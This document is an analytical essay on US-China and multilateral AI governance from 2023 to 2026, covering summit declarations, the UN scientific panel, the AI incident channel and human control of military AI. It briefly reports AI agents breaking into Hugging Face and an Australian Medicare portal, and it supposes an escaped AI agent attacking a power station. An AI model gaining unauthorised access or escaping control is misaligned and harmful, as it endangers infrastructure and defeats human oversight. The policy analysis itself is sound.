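Even with better inspections, governments still have to want an agreement, and the texts they have already signed give some idea of what they want. Since 2023 the United States, China and dozens of other states have repeatedly acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Acknowledging a danger commits a government to little, so what it promised to do and whether it did it are better evidence of what it wants.

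| Text | United States and China | Does it bind? | On catastrophic risk | On human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Both signed | No | Advanced models could cause catastrophic harm | States need to address their protection |
| Seoul summit texts, May 2024 | Only the US signed | No | Severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight | AI should help to protect them |
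| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Both agreed | No | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing in the AI passage |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Only China signed | No | General references to safety | AI policy should respect human rights law |
| UN resolution on a panel and a dialogue, August 2025 | Both accepted it without a vote | It creates two bodies but no rules for AI | The panel assesses risks | A topic for the dialogue |
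| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Both endorsed it | No | General support for secure and trustworthy AI | The emphasis is on access and inclusion |
| US-China arrangement, September 2026 | Both agreed | No | "Risks and benefits" | Nothing in the AI clause |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They also agreed that many of AI's risks are international and are best addressed through cooperation. In practice, they committed only to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each developing their own policies.

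Six months later, in Seoul, governments came closer to agreeing on a limit. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals, before the next summit, in Paris, for thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless developers reduced them. Their examples of such risks included models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

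The Paris summit produced no common thresholds. US Vice-President JD Vance told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

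The companies' promise had more effect than the ministers', since most of the companies later published safety frameworks. But each company chose its own thresholds. Anthropic's February 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise, because the policy does not require the company to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, and the promise contained no such exception.

In New Delhi, more than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. Bletchley was the only other one of the four summits where both countries signed, and neither declaration required them to limit what their companies could build.

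### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence about the technology without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others. Its first two meetings are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, so no government has to accept a negotiated text.

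American support did not last. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel could still help governments cooperate by clarifying which capabilities are dangerous, since groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments failed to cooperate when they were uncertain about the threshold. However, the panel's remit excludes military AI and it cannot inspect companies' unreleased models, so it will know least about the most important systems.

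### Humans and nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It is the most precise limit on the use of AI that the United States and China have stated together.

The statement has no provision for verification, and it probably required little sacrifice. Each president has a strong reason to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war whatever the other does, so neither side had to trust the other much. The promise still has some value, because the Soviet "dead hand" shows that a frightened government might automate part of the decision to launch. But the agreement is weak evidence that the same governments would give up something they want, such as a lead in AI.

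### The September 2026 arrangement

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and their officials held the first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The Americans used it to criticise China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese criticised American trade restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office. Trump and Xi agreed to their own talks in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

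The results came during Xi's state visit to Washington that September. The American wording is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in several details:

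| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry respected the American wording but kept writing "artificial intelligence" itself.

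The difference is harmless for now because both governments mean the same technology. But most researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, so some readers could take a future text on "SI" as a ban on systems that nobody has built, while others could take it as rules for every chatbot.

Neither version of the AI clause mentions human rights, limits AI development or lets either side verify what the other is doing. Human rights are also missing from China's full list of eight outcomes, which includes tariffs and drug enforcement.

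### What the incident channel leaves open

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. They also had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

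The choice of threshold would matter greatly, and two experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, expected different ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because the known damage was limited. A low threshold might produce so many alerts that officials stopped paying attention, while a high one would exclude most of the near misses they could learn from.

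Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in shows why companies need to be required to report.

Even a government that has the information may not want to share it. An honest report of an accident could reveal what a state's systems can do and where its defences are weak, so Triolo expected that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. Governments have the most reason to report an accident when silence might lead to war. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, for example, Washington would urgently want Beijing to know that the attack was not deliberate. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear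 weapons.

That is a good reason to have the channel, and it doesn't require either side to slow down. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspected that September's results were already near the most the two countries could agree on. He thought China was close enough to the American frontier to believe it could catch up.

### The November round

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated the channel, set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could build some trust even though neither government would examine the other's models, because a government that knows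 how its rival tests a system can better judge a claim that the system is safe.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remained under human control, according to the official Chinese account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials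 also held the separate round of talks that both governments had promised for November.

The most specific result came the next day in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He then described the agreement a third way, as a rule that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

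These are three different rules. If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone may not choose its own target. If they must take part only in launching major operations, a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines. That rule would not have prevented the reported killing of three Ukrainians by autonomous Russian drones. The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did in Gaza, is involved in it.

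Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should control military AI goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its basis is weaker. No written statement issued after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's public remarks about human control support it only in general terms. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

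Other actions by the United States and China also give reason for caution. In February 2026, at a summit in Spain on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on its responsible use, but neither of the two did. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

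Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A rule that slows decisions in battle is much harder to keep than one about launching nuclear weapons, because each side would suspect the other of breaking it, and nobody has suggested how either could check.

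Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. He wanted the United States to stay ahead, partly to defend itself against Chinese models. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes his claim that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from those models. He was wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal were OpenAI's. The incident channel will work badly if either government makes the same kind of mistake and assumes that dangerous AI comes only from the other.

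### Petitions, warnings and Trump's answer

Scientists and campaigners have asked for much more than governments have agreed to. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with strong enforcement. No such agreement exists yet.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how states would verify compliance.

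People in the AI industry also spoke out in 2026. In July, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Amodei's similarly titled essay. On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, Amodei and Altman warned the UN Security Council about AI's dangers. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, wrote in an essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI.

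Trump's position has been fairly consistent. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November, he called AI "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle it, according to VOA. He also repeated that whoever wins the race wins.

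But Trump is willing to cooperate on rules as long as this does not slow the United States much or lose it much money. After Shenzhen, Frudd reports, he announced "joint guardrails" with China and told a journalist that both leaders wanted moderate regulation for safety. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he rates the winner's advantage as very high and the harm from a catastrophe as too low to justify a halt.

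The two governments agreed to a dialogue in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain that agreement. But the incident channel first appeared in September, after the attack and weeks of public alarm. Accidents may therefore have done more than petitions about extinction to produce a practical measure, although the timing alone cannot prove it.

Warnings about catastrophe have also produced institutions. After Bletchley, Britain and the United States set up bodies to test advanced models, and Britain commissioned the first International AI Safety Report. These give governments information they could use in a later agreement, but no government has accepted a limit on the AI it may build. Governments that think the danger is small would behave this way, but so would frightened governments in an assurance game that do not trust each other. The latter would have good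 reason to press for verification, but neither side's clause on AI provides for any.

### Security and rights in separate forums

China and the United States have both accepted human rights language about AI. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution without a vote, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. Taken literally, this would rule out much of the surveillance in Xinjiang. But the resolution has no enforcement mechanism, so China could support it without changing its practices.

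The major powers rarely address existential risk and human rights together when they make practical arrangements on AI. When Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI in 2023, Biden also raised Chinese abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, but as a separate matter. Bessent gave two purposes for the 2026 dialogue, guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, and neither concerns how the two governments treat their own people. Türk raised both extinction and repression in a speech in September, but he was speaking to the Human Rights Council, which has no power over American or Chinese AI companies.

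The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution and the remit of the UN's scientific panel both exclude military AI, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence. The US-China understanding covers military AI but not rights. An armed force that uses AI to choose targets, or an intelligence agency that uses it to track dissidents, could therefore fall outside most of what governments have agreed since 2023. General human rights law still applies to both, but its enforcement has always been weak.

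Campaigners for stricter AI rules have combined existential risk and human rights more successfully. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists systematic human rights violations among the dangers, alongside engineered pandemics, and the Statement on Superintelligence names both the loss of civil liberties and human extinction. But these petitions only needed signatures from people who already agreed, whereas the United States would have to give China something in return for a promise about surveillance.

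There is a practical case for leaving rights out of the dialogue. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic aim was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. An American demand about Xinjiang might end that conversation, and a channel for discussing AI incidents could save lives regardless of China's human rights record. But while both leaders agree that AI should remain under human control, that principle addresses only the danger of losing control of AI. A government could follow it and still use a perfectly obedient system against its own citizens.
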